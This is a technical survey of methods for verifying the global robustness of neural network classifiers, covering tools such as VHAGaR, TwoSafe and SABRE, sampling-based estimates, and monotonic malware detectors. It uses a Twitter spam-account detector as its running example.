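Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested VHAGaR on six image classifiers with 20 to 2,077 neurons. They compared it with Marabou, which they extended with a binary search for the bound, and gave both three hours per problem. The average gap between the lower and upper limits was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, and VHAGaR was 130.6 times as fast. They don't state the gap's unit, but their tables suggest that it is the margin itself, which varies greatly between networks. The highest possible margin averages 3.3 in one of the digit networks and 147 in another.

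The table below uses percentages to make comparison easier, where 100% is the highest margin that any possible input can reach. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the results are averages over pairs of classes.

| Images | Neurons | Allowed change | VHAGaR's limits | VHAGaR's time | Marabou's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100 | Every pixel by up to 0.05 | 57–58% | 4 minutes | 30–157% |
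| Digits | 550 | Every pixel by up to 0.05 | 23–44% | 180 minutes | 3–181% |
| Digits | 2,077 | Every pixel by up to 0.05 | 25–25% | 5 minutes | 0–304% |
| Digits | 2,077 | Black 5×5 square near the centre | 18–19% | 2 minutes | 0–307% |
| Digits | 2,077 | Shift by one to three pixels each way | 99–99% | 4 minutes | 0–302% |
| Clothing | 550 | Every pixel by up to 0.05 | 30–59% | 178 minutes | 7–224% |
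| Photographs | 664 | Any change within a 5×5 patch | 29–34% | 35 minutes | 0–303% |

Marabou's average upper limit was above 100% in every test, and no input has a margin that high, so these limits contain no information. The gap of 154.7 therefore mostly reflects Marabou's failure to find a useful upper limit, and its exact size means little. Marabou answers only yes-or-no questions, and when it runs out of time on one, the limits don't change. The comparison is good evidence that a solver should optimise the margin directly, but it doesn't measure how well Marabou performs on the yes-or-no questions its developers built it to answer.

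A tight bound can still give a weak guarantee. For the network with 2,077 neurons, the highest margin of any image in the dataset averaged 42% of the possible maximum. The 25% bound for small pixel changes is below that, so its guarantee covers some real images, but the 99% bound for shifts covers none. Over all the tests, VHAGaR's upper bound averaged 0.9 times the highest margin in the dataset, so many of the guarantees apply to few real images or none. A defender could likewise compare a spam detector's bound with the scores of known spam accounts.

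The bound also depends on which mistake an attacker wants. With a black 5×5 square, the 550-neuron network could not mistake a 5 for a 4 at margins above 2, but it could mistake a 5 for a 0 at margins up to 13.

### Where the speed comes from

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen switched off some parts of VHAGaR to see which ones matter. Most of its speed comes from the relations between neurons, since the full verifier was 78.6 times as fast as the basic two-copy program but only 1.7 times as fast as a version that kept the relations and left out the attack.

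They help most when the change affects a small part of the image. For a black 3×3 square, VHAGaR finished in under a minute, while the basic program still had limits of 4% and 24% after three hours. For a change in brightness, which affects every pixel, VHAGaR took 5 and 19 minutes. If each pixel's value can rise or fall independently, the inputs provide no fixed order, and two of the four such tests in the table took nearly the full three hours.

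Changing only an account's share of tweets with links is like adding the small black square to an image, because the other inputs stay the same. But in the image networks that benefited most, each first-layer neuron reads only a small patch of pixels, so the square doesn't affect many of them. In an ordinary network for account data, each first-layer neuron reads every feature. If the link share falls, the verifier can determine whether each neuron's value rises or falls, but few or none of the values stay the same. The gain would probably be smaller than for images, although a detector with 15 features could be a much smaller network. Neither group tested a security classifier.

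The number of neurons is thus a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues wrote that verifiers for global robustness were limited to tens of neurons, although VHAGaR had handled 2,077 two years earlier for a margin-based property. Fukuda and colleagues report results for an image network with 9,518 neurons, but for that network they compare only pairs within a small box around one image. A proof for such a box doesn't cover inputs outside it, while VHAGaR's bounds apply to every possible image.

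## How does tracking the difference between two inputs make verification faster?

When two inputs are close, most neurons have similar values for both. A program that describes two separate copies of the network contains this information only indirectly, through the limit on the distance between the inputs, and a solver may need many case splits to recover it. A verifier can avoid much of that work by calculating, layer by layer, how much each neuron's value can differ between the two copies.

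### Three bounds on one network

Take the toy network again,

output = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂),

with inputs between 0 and 1 that may each change by up to 0.1. Its output always lies between 0 and 2. If a verifier bounds each run separately and then subtracts, it can conclude only that the outputs differ by at most 2. This is true of any two inputs, so the limit of 0.1 has had no effect.

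If x₁ and x₂ change by d₁ and d₂, then x₁ + x₂ changes by d₁ + d₂, and x₁ − x₂ changes by d₁ − d₂. Under that limit, each of these changes is at most 0.2. ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so each neuron's output also changes by at most 0.2. Adding the two limits gives a bound of 0.4, using only a few additions and no on/off variables.

The true maximum is 0.2. The bound of 0.4 is too high because it assumes both neurons can rise by 0.2 at once. For x₁ + x₂ to rise by 0.2, d₂ must be 0.1, but for x₁ − x₂ to rise by 0.2, d₂ must be −0.1.

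### The difference between two ReLU outputs

To rule out such conflicts, a verifier can express each bound in terms of d₁ and d₂ instead of immediately reducing it to a number. This requires a linear description of how ReLU changes a difference.

Suppose a neuron's weighted sum changes by Δh and its output by Δz. If the neuron is on for both inputs, Δz equals Δh. If it is off for both, Δz is 0. If it switches, Δz is somewhere in between. So Δz always lies between 0 and Δh, whatever the weighted sum was to begin with. When Δh can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the possible pairs (Δh, Δz) form two triangles that meet at zero. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, enclosed both triangles between two straight lines:

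l(u − Δh) / (u − l) ≤ Δz ≤ u(Δh − l) / (u − l).

In the toy network, the neuron for x₁ + x₂ is never off, so its output changes by exactly d₁ + d₂. For the other neuron, l is −0.2 and u is 0.2, so its output rises by at most 0.1 + (d₁ − d₂)/2. The total change is therefore at most

d₁ + d₂ + 0.1 + (d₁ − d₂)/2 = 1.5d₁ + 0.5d₂ + 0.1 ≤ 0.3.

The bound falls from 0.4 to 0.3 because the effects of d₂ on the two neurons now partly cancel. Adding the same lines to an exact solver also lowers its first estimate for this network, computed with fractional on/off variables, from 0.7 to 0.3.

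### From two networks to two inputs

Researchers first tracked differences to compare two versions of a network on the same input, such as the original and a compressed copy. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen et al., 2020) pairs each neuron with its counterpart in the other network and bounds the difference between them layer by layer. In a small example from a follow-up paper, *NeuroDiff* (2020), subtracting two separately computed output ranges gives a difference between −21.83 and 21.12. ReluDiff's method narrows this to between −3.11 and 2.56, because it compares the networks from the first layer instead of letting errors build up in both before comparing them.

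Wang and colleagues applied the idea to one network with two inputs. Earlier encodings linked the two copies of the network only at their inputs and outputs. Their encoding, which they call interleaving, adds a variable for the difference between the copies at every hidden neuron. A verifier can then solve the network a few layers at a time, passing on the ranges of each neuron and its difference. It uses the linear bounds for most ReLUs and treats exactly only those with the loosest bounds.

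One example network has three ReLUs and a true maximum change of 0.2. When it is solved in pieces, the older encoding gives a bound of 1.5 because it loses the link between the copies after the first piece. Interleaving gives a bound of 0.3.

They then tested networks that predict the fuel use of cars, with an allowed change of 0.001 per input, and networks that recognise handwritten digits, with an allowed change of 2/255 per pixel:

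| Task | Neurons | Time, exact two-copy program | Time, interleaved | True largest change | Interleaved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel use | 16 | 0.8 seconds | 1 second | 0.050 | 0.065 |
| Fuel use | 32 | 74 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.048 | 0.067 |
| Fuel use | 64 | Over 24 hours | 50 seconds | At least 0.045 | 0.073 |
| Digits | 5,824 | – | 3.5 hours | At least 0.52 | 1.52 |

The "at least" figures come from attacks, so the bound for the digit network may be almost three times too high. It still gives a guarantee for some images. The bound is 1.52 for one class score and 1.18 for another, so no allowed change can reverse a lead of more than 1.52 + 1.18 = 2.70 between those two classes.

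A loose bound can also be enough for an engineering decision. Wang and colleagues studied a simulated car whose network estimates the distance to the car ahead from a camera image. Changing every pixel by up to 2/255 moves the estimate by at most 0.057. Adding 0.073, the network's largest error on its dataset, gives 0.130, which is within the 0.14 the car's controller can tolerate. But this does not prove the car is safe for every image the camera could take, because the 0.073 was measured on a finite set of images.

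In 2024, Banerjee, Xu and Singh tightened the bounds further with a verifier called RaVeN. As Fukuda and colleagues describe it, RaVeN first checks whether each neuron in each copy must be on, must be off or could be either. If a neuron is off in both copies, the difference in its output is zero, however much its weighted sum changes. If it is on in both, the difference in its output equals the difference in its weighted sum. RaVeN needs the two straight lines only for neurons whose state is uncertain in both copies and whose difference could be positive or negative. It is fast, but it cannot tighten its bounds if they are too loose to prove the property.

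### What a zonotope is

The 2026 tool of Athavale and colleagues, called TwoSafe, represents sets of inputs as zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre and several generators, which are directions in which a point can move away from the centre. Each generator has a multiplier between −1 and 1. For the toy network, the set of all inputs is

x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are the multipliers. Weighted sums of a zonotope are exact:

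x₁ + x₂ = 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂
x₁ − x₂ = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂.

Both lines contain the same e₁ and e₂, so they preserve the information that the two neurons depend on the same inputs. An ordinary interval for each neuron would lose that information.

A ReLU that could be on or off has a bend at zero, which a zonotope cannot reproduce. The verifier replaces it with a straight line and adds a generator to cover the error. Here it replaces max(0, x₁ − x₂) with

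0.25 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃.

The output is then 1.25 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃, which lies between 0 and 2.5, while the true range is 0 to 2. (Athavale and colleagues print 0.5 for both the constant and the e₃ term in the ReLU's replacement. Their version is also valid but looser, with an output between 0 and 3.)

When a verifier compares two runs, each run needs its own extra generator, and the two don't cancel. Even if both inputs are identical, subtracting one output from the other leaves 0.25e₃ − 0.25e₃′, a difference of up to 0.5. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) solves this by passing a third zonotope through the network to track the difference directly. When the inputs and networks are identical, this third zonotope is zero at every layer.

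### Encoding a pair of inputs

Teuber's method compares two networks on the same input, so the difference always starts at zero. For global robustness, the two inputs differ, and Athavale and colleagues had to find a way to describe all allowed pairs. They explain why three simple encodings fail, using one feature x between 0 and 1 that may change by up to 0.1 to x′:

- **One shared generator.** Both x and x′ are 0.5 + 0.5e₁, and the difference is 0.1e₂. These statements contradict each other, because x and x′ are always equal. The encoding leaves out pairs such as (0, 0.1), so a "proof" could miss a violation.
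- **Separate generators.** Here x is 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x′ is 0.5 + 0.5e₂. Subtracting them gives a difference of up to 1 instead of 0.1. Replacing this difference with 0.1e₃ corrects its size but disconnects it from x and x′, which makes later bounds looser.
- **An extra generator for the changed input.** Here x is 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x′ is x + 0.1e₂, so x′ ranges from −0.1 to 1.1. If the feature is the share of tweets with links, the verifier could report a counterexample with a share of −10%. Shrinking the e₁ term to keep x′ in range would limit x to between 0.1 and 0.9 and leave out real accounts.

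TwoSafe instead uses one generator that both inputs share and two small ones that belong to one input each:

x = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂
x′ = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃
x − x′ = 0.05e₂ − 0.05e₃.

The multiplier e₁ sets a shared position between 0.05 and 0.95. Each input can move up to 0.05 from that position, so both stay between 0 and 1 and are never more than 0.1 apart. For example, the pair (0, 0.1) has e₁ = −1, e₂ = −1 and e₃ = 1. Athavale and colleagues call this a halo, after the region around each shared position. They used the proof checker Isabelle to prove that it contains exactly the allowed pairs.

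Sharing e₁ helps in the ReLU layers, where the verifier has to bound combinations such as (x − x′) − x/2. The true range of this expression is −0.55 to 0.05, and the halo encoding gives exactly that range. A disconnected difference gives a wider range, −0.6 to 0.1. For the whole toy network, the halo encoding bounds the output change at 0.3, the same as the linear bounds of Wang and colleagues.

### Splitting without losing pairs

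If the bounds are too loose to settle the property, TwoSafe splits the problem into two smaller ones. A verifier for local robustness can cut the range of an input, say at 0.5, and check each half. This would be unsound for pairs of inputs, because the verifier would never check a pair such as (0.48, 0.53), which has one input on each side of the cut.

TwoSafe splits the range of a generator instead. Halving the range of e₁ gives shared positions from 0.05 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.95. With the halo included, the inputs range from 0 to 0.55 in one part and from 0.45 to 1 in the other. Every allowed pair lies in at least one of these overlapping parts. TwoSafe can also halve the range of e₂ or e₃, which narrows how far one of the inputs can move. It estimates which generator has the most influence on the output and splits that one.

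### Why confidence thresholds help

A bound on the difference doesn't always make a property easier to prove. Teuber and colleagues found that it did not help them prove that two networks always give the same label, because even a tiny change in output can change a label. For example, if an account's spam score may be just above zero, a bound of 0.3 on how far it can fall is no more useful than a bound of 2.

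With a confidence threshold, however, the bound on how far the score can move doesn't have to be tight. An account classified as malicious with at least 90% confidence scores at least 2.2. If the score can move by at most 0.3, the other account scores at least 1.9 and is also classified as malicious. Any bound below 2.2 would be enough. The symmetric property is violated only if the network is also confident in the other label, so the score would have to fall by at least 4.4. With a threshold of this kind, Teuber and colleagues certified more than four times as many comparisons between networks as α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier.

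### What TwoSafe proved

Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe on four networks, with a limit of two hours per check. The table shows most of their results, with the allowed change given as a share of each input's range. A time in the table means that TwoSafe proved the property.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Allowed change | Threshold | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 4 | 7 | 5% | 60% | 1.5 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
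| Particle physics | 16 | 80 | 0.1% | 70% | Timeout | Timeout |
| Particle physics | 16 | 80 | 0.1% | 80% | Timeout | 58 seconds |
| Particle physics | 16 | 80 | 0.1% | 90% | 0.7 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.1–2% | 60% | Timeout | 115 minutes |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.1–2% | 70% | 112 minutes | 106 minutes |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.1–2% | 99% | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
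| Human activities | 561 | 500 | 0.05% | 60% | 1.4 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Human activities | 561 | 500 | 0.5% | 80% | Timeout | Timeout |
| Human activities | 561 | 500 | 0.5% | 90% | Timeout | 11 seconds |
| Human activities | 561 | 500 | 0.5% | 99% | 2.5 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

Higher thresholds usually made the checks faster, as the argument about confidence suggests. The symmetric check was often slower than the asymmetric one, although it tests a weaker property. Because the asymmetric property implies the symmetric one, running the asymmetric check first can save time. For the particle-physics network at a 90% threshold, the asymmetric proof took 0.7 seconds and made the 38-second symmetric proof unnecessary.

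The activity network has the most inputs and neurons, yet its proofs took seconds and needed no splits. The aircraft network needed 168,798 splits for the symmetric property at 60%. One likely reason is that the activity network's developers trained it with L1 regularisation, a penalty that pushes weights toward zero. Earlier research found that this makes verification easier. A platform could train a spam detector in the same way.

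The aircraft results are weaker than they look in the table. They cover only a small box in the input space, where three of the five input variables range over intervals 0.05 to 0.08 wide and the other two over intervals 1 wide. The guarantee may also hold trivially, since TwoSafe found no confident input in this box.

### Splitting on the sign of the difference

Most of the error in the linear bounds comes from enclosing both triangles at once, so SABRE, the verifier from Fukuda and colleagues, treats each triangle as a separate case. In one case the neuron's weighted sum rises from the first input to the second, and in the other it falls.

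For the toy network, one split is enough:

- If d₁ − d₂ ≥ 0, the output of the neuron for x₁ − x₂ rises by at most d₁ − d₂. The total rise is at most (d₁ + d₂) + (d₁ − d₂) = 2d₁ ≤ 0.2.
- If d₁ − d₂ ≤ 0, that neuron's output cannot rise. The total rise is at most d₁ + d₂ ≤ 0.2.

Both cases give the true maximum of 0.2. An ordinary solver would have to split on whether the neuron is on or off separately for each copy. Splitting on the sign leaves some error that on/off splits would eventually remove. Even when the sign is known, Δz can be anywhere between 0 and Δh, so SABRE may fail to prove a true property no matter how long it runs.

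SABRE starts by running RaVeN. If RaVeN cannot settle the problem, SABRE estimates how much each possible split would tighten the final bound, makes the split with the largest estimated improvement, and repeats the process on both resulting cases. Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems, with time limits from 7 minutes to 2 hours. The task in each was to determine whether a network's output can change by more than a given amount.

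| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 47% |
| Digits, fully connected network | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 54% |
| Digits, convolutional network | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 32% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 21% |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 36% |
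| All | – | 817 | 115 | 204 | 39% |

Splitting on the sign almost tripled the number of solved problems, but 61% remained unsolved. When the same program used on/off splits instead, it added only 93 or 98 problems to RaVeN's total, depending on how it chose the neurons. Sign splits on randomly chosen neurons added 116. The kind of split therefore seems to matter a lot, though the choice of neuron mattered more for photographs and traffic signs, where random sign splits added only 8 and 9 problems.

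For photographs, on/off splits did better overall, adding up to 31 problems compared with SABRE's 23. Their advantage came from the smallest changes. When each pixel could change by 1/256, on/off splits added 16 problems and SABRE added 5, but at 3/256 they added 4 and SABRE added 8. Fukuda and colleagues conclude that splitting on the sign becomes more useful as differences grow. This is promising for spam detection, where changes can be very large.

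Each image problem covers only a small box around one image, with every pixel within 12/256 of its original value. Only the aircraft problems cover wider operating ranges. Wang and colleagues' digit network had fewer neurons than SABRE's largest network, but their bound applied to every possible image.

### What a spam-account network would need

The evaluations of TwoSafe and SABRE did not include a network for detecting spam accounts or for any other security task. Size is probably not the main obstacle, because a network for Chen and colleagues' 15 Twitter features would have about as many inputs as the particle-physics network, and 80 ReLUs might be enough for it.

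The size of the allowed changes is a bigger problem. The stability and high-confidence properties let a spammer set a low-cost feature to any value, a change of up to 100% of its range. The largest change TwoSafe allowed was 5%, on a network with seven neurons, and on the 500-ReLU network it was 0.5%. SABRE's aircraft problems allowed changes of 0.1, a hundred times as much as TwoSafe allowed for the same kind of network, but they limit how much the output changes and do not guarantee that the label stays the same.

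Large changes also reduce the benefit of tracking differences. If a feature can take any value in both inputs, its two values are independent, so any remaining benefit comes from features that stay the same. In the toy network, suppose a spammer can change newness, x₂, freely while the share of tweets with links, x₁, stays fixed. The output can then change by at most 1. The linear difference bounds give exactly 1, while bounding the runs separately still gives 2. If x₁ changes freely and x₂ stays fixed, the true maximum is 2, so tracking the difference gains nothing. Tracking the difference would probably help with a real detector if the high-cost features, which stay fixed, strongly influenced the score.

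Some evidence suggests that verification is easier when only a few features can change. On 45 image problems, SABRE solved 24 when every pixel could change and 41 when only an eighth of them could. With an eighth of the pixels changing, an average of only 17 of the 2,068 neurons in the two copies were undecided, meaning they could be either on or off, so the other pixels were probably fixed at the values of one image. In a spam detector, however, the unchanged features must be equal in both accounts but can have any value, which leaves many more neurons undecided.

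The 98% confidence threshold would help, because a verifier could use quite loose bounds to prove that the score cannot fall by more than 3.89, especially if only one feature changes at a time.

The small-neighbourhood property is closest to what these tools already verify. For a feature spread evenly over its range, the allowed change of 10% of a standard deviation is about 2.9% of the range, which is more than TwoSafe allowed in any network except the smallest. It would be a much smaller share of the range for follower counts, because a few huge accounts stretch that range. A defender could therefore start with this property, but it would not protect against a spammer who cuts the share of tweets with links from 70% to 10%.

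## What can sampling say about all inputs?

Sampling needs no solver. A program draws inputs at random, runs the network on them and estimates how often a property fails. This works for networks far too large for an exact verifier, but the result describes most inputs under a chosen distribution, not all inputs.

### What 3,000 clean samples prove

Suppose a platform draws accounts independently from a fixed distribution and tests whether its detector is locally robust at each one. Let p be the true share of accounts at which it is not. The probability that n tests in a row find no violation is

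(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0497. If the true rate were 0.1% or more, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time, so the platform can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, n clean samples give a bound of about 3/n, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million samples. A single violation among the 3,000 would raise the bound to 0.16%.

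The formula does not include the size of the network or the number of features. But the samples must be independent. If a spammer made 500 of the 3,000 accounts from one template, the platform learns little more from those 500 than it would from one of them.

A clean run is possible only if few accounts lie near the boundary between the labels, since any useful detector fails the test there.

### Testing one input

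Each test involves infinitely many neighbours of a sampled account. If an exact local verifier performs the test, the 95% statement covers every allowed change to an account.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, used exact verifiers to find the largest change to each image that leaves the network's classification the same. They studied 12 networks that classify handwritten digits, with up to 100 training and 100 test images for each. Ordinary binary search took about 13 verifier runs and 2.8 hours of processor time per image. At that speed per run, checking 3,000 images for a single size of change would take about four weeks on one processor core.

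For 11 of the 12 networks, the limits were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. The limits for training and test images did not differ significantly. Bosman and colleagues conclude that a modest sample could be enough to estimate a network's robustness on new images. However, a sample of 100 images provides little information about the most fragile image in 10,000, the kind an attacker looks for. The method also worked less well on harder tasks. For four photo classifiers trained to resist attacks, the verifier could not answer any query for more than half of the correctly classified test images.

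Most methods replace the exact check with a second round of sampling, drawing random neighbours and counting how many get a different label. In the toy detector, a quarter of the neighbours of the account at (0.55, 0.4) are benign, so a random sample of ten would include none of them only 6% of the time. With hundreds of features, the share of neighbours with a different label can be far smaller. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls this share the adversarial density. Its tool handled large image networks within an hour, including cases that exact verifiers had not resolved.

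### Averages over pairs and neighbours

An early global version came from Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*. They draw both x and x′ from the distribution of real inputs and require that, among pairs at most ε apart,

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k · ‖x′ − x‖ with probability at least 1 − p.

Mangal and colleagues proposed an algorithm for checking a Lipschitz bound that may fail for a small share of input pairs. It works backwards through two copies of the network to find a region that contains every violating pair. It then samples only inside that region and multiplies the violation rate there by the region's probability. Suppose the region holds 0.01% of all pairs and a tenth of the samples from it are violations. The overall rate is then 0.001%, and ordinary sampling would need 100,000 pairs on average to find one violation. They had not yet implemented the algorithm.

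In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) tested a photo classifier with 797,788 parameters, one class at a time. They took 100 images per class and sampled neighbours of those the network classified correctly, changing each pixel by up to 0.04. From these samples they estimated how often the network's confidence in the class moves by less than 0.07, assuming that confidence scores follow a bell curve. Testing each class took less than 21 minutes. The average estimates ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes, although the airplane images concentrated on a single model, the Airbus A320.

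The differences between classes are less certain than these figures suggest. Levy and colleagues allowed an error of five percentage points, more than ten times the gap between the best and worst class. They bounded the chance of a larger error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 can stray from the true mean:

P(error ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

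For n = 100 and t = 0.05, the right-hand side is 1.2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The paper obtained much smaller values by assuming that scores vary within a narrow range, which it estimated from the same images. Without that assumption, 95% confidence would require 738 images per class.

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, measure what they call tower robustness, the probability that a random neighbour of a random input gets that input's correct label. For each test image, they use an exact binomial test, which extends the calculation for clean runs to runs with some errors. An image passes if the test indicates, with an error probability of at most α, that no more than a share κ of its neighbours are misclassified. If a share P of images passes, tower robustness is at least

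(1 − κ)(P − α) / (1 + α).

With κ and α both at 10%, even a network whose images all pass gets a bound of only 74%. With both at 1%, the bound rises to 97%. Mu and Lim compared six training methods on 10,000 digit images and 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The best bound for the photographs was just over 90.6%.

Average robustness can be high even when every image has a misclassified neighbour. If one in a thousand neighbours of each image gets the wrong label, tower robustness is 99.9%, but an attacker can still succeed on every image. The average can also rank networks differently from a proof. A network trained specifically for provable robustness got one of the lowest bounds in the comparison.

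### Sampling meaningful inputs

Samples from the whole input space would mostly be nonsense. Fijalkow (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proposed defining the inputs that matter with a generative model, which learns to produce realistic examples. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* uses a probabilistic program, which builds each example through a series of random choices that depend on one another. In its experiments, the program generates characters from 50 classes. A program for Twitter accounts could first choose an account's age at random, then a follower count typical of that age, and add links only if the account has tweets.

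The experiments measured how rare violations are around each character. A character counts as robust at threshold t if at most a share t of its neighbours get a different label. For t = 10⁻¹⁰, random sampling would need about ten billion neighbours to find one violation. A technique called multi-level splitting gets there in stages:

1. It draws 200 random neighbours and keeps the 20 that are closest to a change of label.
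2. It makes small random changes to these 20 until it has 200 neighbours that are at least as close.
3. It repeats the selection until some neighbours get a different label.

Each stage narrows the search to about a tenth of the previous set, so ten stages reach a share of 10⁻¹⁰. This takes roughly 20,000 runs of the network with the settings in the experiments. To cover more characters, the full method used splitting on only 60 of them and predicted the violation shares of the others from the average and spread of their neighbours' margins.

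| Method | Characters | Robust at t = 10⁻⁵ | Robust at t = 10⁻¹⁰ | Robust at t = 10⁻¹⁵ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neighbours | 25 | 96.7% | – | – | 123 minutes |
| Splitting | 70 | 94.9% | 87.6% | 76.4% | 121 minutes |
| Splitting and prediction | 800 | 95.0% | 86.4% | 73.5% | 115 minutes |

Random sampling of 100,000 neighbours per character found no counterexamples at the two smaller thresholds. In the last row, about 21% of characters have a violating share between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁵. For most of these, 100,000 random neighbours would include no violations, although violations exist and a guided search can find them. Of the 800 values behind the last row, 740 are predictions, but the row's figures varied the least when the researchers repeated the experiment 30 times.

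A newer approach replaces the samples with a proof. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2026) train a second network to model which inputs are likely, and an exact verifier then checks every input in the likely region. For a two-layer digit classifier and very small input changes, one proof took 3.7 seconds, about as long as 170 separate local checks. But problems with the verifier forced them to shrink the region to less than 1% of its intended size. They acknowledge that the method does not give a guarantee for the whole input space.

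| Source | What they sample | What the result establishes | Networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mangal and colleagues | Pairs of close inputs | Most pairs obey a Lipschitz bound | None |
| Levy and colleagues | Images of one class and their neighbours | Average share of neighbours with a similar confidence | One with 797,788 parameters |
| *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* | Generated characters and their neighbours | Share of characters with very few violating neighbours | One character classifier |
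| Mu and Lim | Test images and their neighbours | Lower bound on the share of neighbours with the correct label | Digit and photo classifiers from six training methods |
| Bosman and colleagues | Training and test images | A proven safe distance for each image | 12 digit networks, plus harder ones with many timeouts |

### Spammers do not draw at random

Suppose 0.1% of the account variants a spammer might create evade the detector. A spammer who knows nothing about the detector and tries variants at random needs 1,000 attempts on average, which cost about $100 in registration codes. The spammer can then copy the variant that worked. The 0.1% rate was correct for the original distribution of variants, but it doesn't apply to these copies because they come from a different distribution.

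How much protection remains depends on how strongly the spammer can concentrate the inputs. If no region is more than c times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, the violation rate is at most

c · p.

Ordinary drift that makes some accounts five times as common raises a bound of 0.1% to only 0.5%. A spammer who copies one rare profile may make it a million times as common, which would make the bound useless. A guarantee against an attacker has to hold for every distribution, including one that puts all its weight on a single violation, so it is possible only if there are no violations. Mangal and colleagues therefore limit their definition to settings without an attacker.

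Real spammers can also do better than random guessing. Multi-level splitting needs only the network's scores, so a spammer who can see a detector's scores could use it to evade the detector. A spammer who sees only the labels would have a harder search.

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* argues that very rare violations can be ignored because random noise can protect against them. If a spammer finds a one-in-a-billion point that the detector gets wrong, and the platform slightly randomises each account's features before classifying it, the noise will almost always move the account off that point. Noise is a reasonable defence when attackers can make only tiny changes, but it does little against a spammer who cuts the share of tweets with links from 70% to 10%, because the detector may label everything near the new account benign.

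### What the estimates are good for

Sampling can still refute a global property with certainty, because one counterexample is enough. Tests by class can also show which kinds of input a network is weak on, and the character experiments produced varied counterexamples that developers could add to the training data.

Sampling's main advantage is scale. Levy and colleagues' method also needs only the network's outputs, so an outside auditor could use it without seeing the weights. Sampling can also help conventional verifiers. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) combined sampling with calculated bounds and got answers with at least 99% confidence on competition problems where leading formal verifiers had failed.

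Developers often want to know which of two networks is more robust. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) point out in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that local checks on a test set help with this comparison, even without a guarantee for other inputs. With 3,000 samples, developers can usually distinguish violation rates of 1% and 2%, but not 0.01% and 0.02%, because the expected number of violations at those lower rates is below one.

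The ranking may also depend on the size of the change, so a comparison at a single size can miss a reversal. In experiments by Bosman and colleagues, one digit classifier was robust at 100% of its correctly classified training images and another at 93% when each pixel could change by up to 0.012. At 0.04, the first fell to 49% and the second to 66%.

For a spam detector, the choice of distribution matters at least as much. A defender could take known spam accounts, give their low-cost features random values and count how many evade the detector. If none of 3,000 independent trials succeeded, the defender could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such random changes would evade the detector. This test is more relevant to evasion than one on unmodified accounts, but it doesn't cover a spammer who uses the detector's responses to choose the changes.

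## Which guarantees exist for malware, fraud and intrusion detection?

Malware detection has the clearest guarantees that hold for all inputs. Several malware detectors are monotonic in features that attackers can easily add but not easily remove, so adding harmless content cannot lower a malicious program's score. The guarantees for PDF malware and most of those for network intrusion are local. A few credit-decision models have global guarantees.

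### Malware padded with harmless content

Malware authors often add content typical of harmless software. The malware still works, and the added content may make an ordinary detector less likely to flag it. Removing content is harder because the malware may need it to run. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues built a detector for Windows programs around this difference in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018).

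They started with about 200,000 features in 13 categories and asked how easily an attacker could change each one. They kept features that are hard to change, or easy to change in only one direction, and dropped those that attackers can set as they like, such as the network addresses a program contacts. About 100,000 features in eight categories remained. Some of them needed a new form before a monotonic detector could use them:

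| Original feature | Monotonic version |
|---|---|
| A given company has signed the program | A given trusted company has not signed it |
| Number of files opened | At least 1, at least 2, at least 4 and so on |
| Which packer (a tool that hides a program's contents) the author used | The author used some packer |
| Library loaded at the start, or while running | Library loaded at either time |

Removing a signature is easy and obtaining one from a trusted company is hard, so the new version of that feature raises the score when a signature is removed.

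Incer and colleagues used XGBoost's option for monotonic trees. They trained on 500,000 scan reports from before a chosen date, tested on the next 40,000, and repeated this for five dates. On average, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of the malware with a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. The experiment doesn't separate how much of the 12.7-point loss came from dropping features and how much from enforcing monotonicity.

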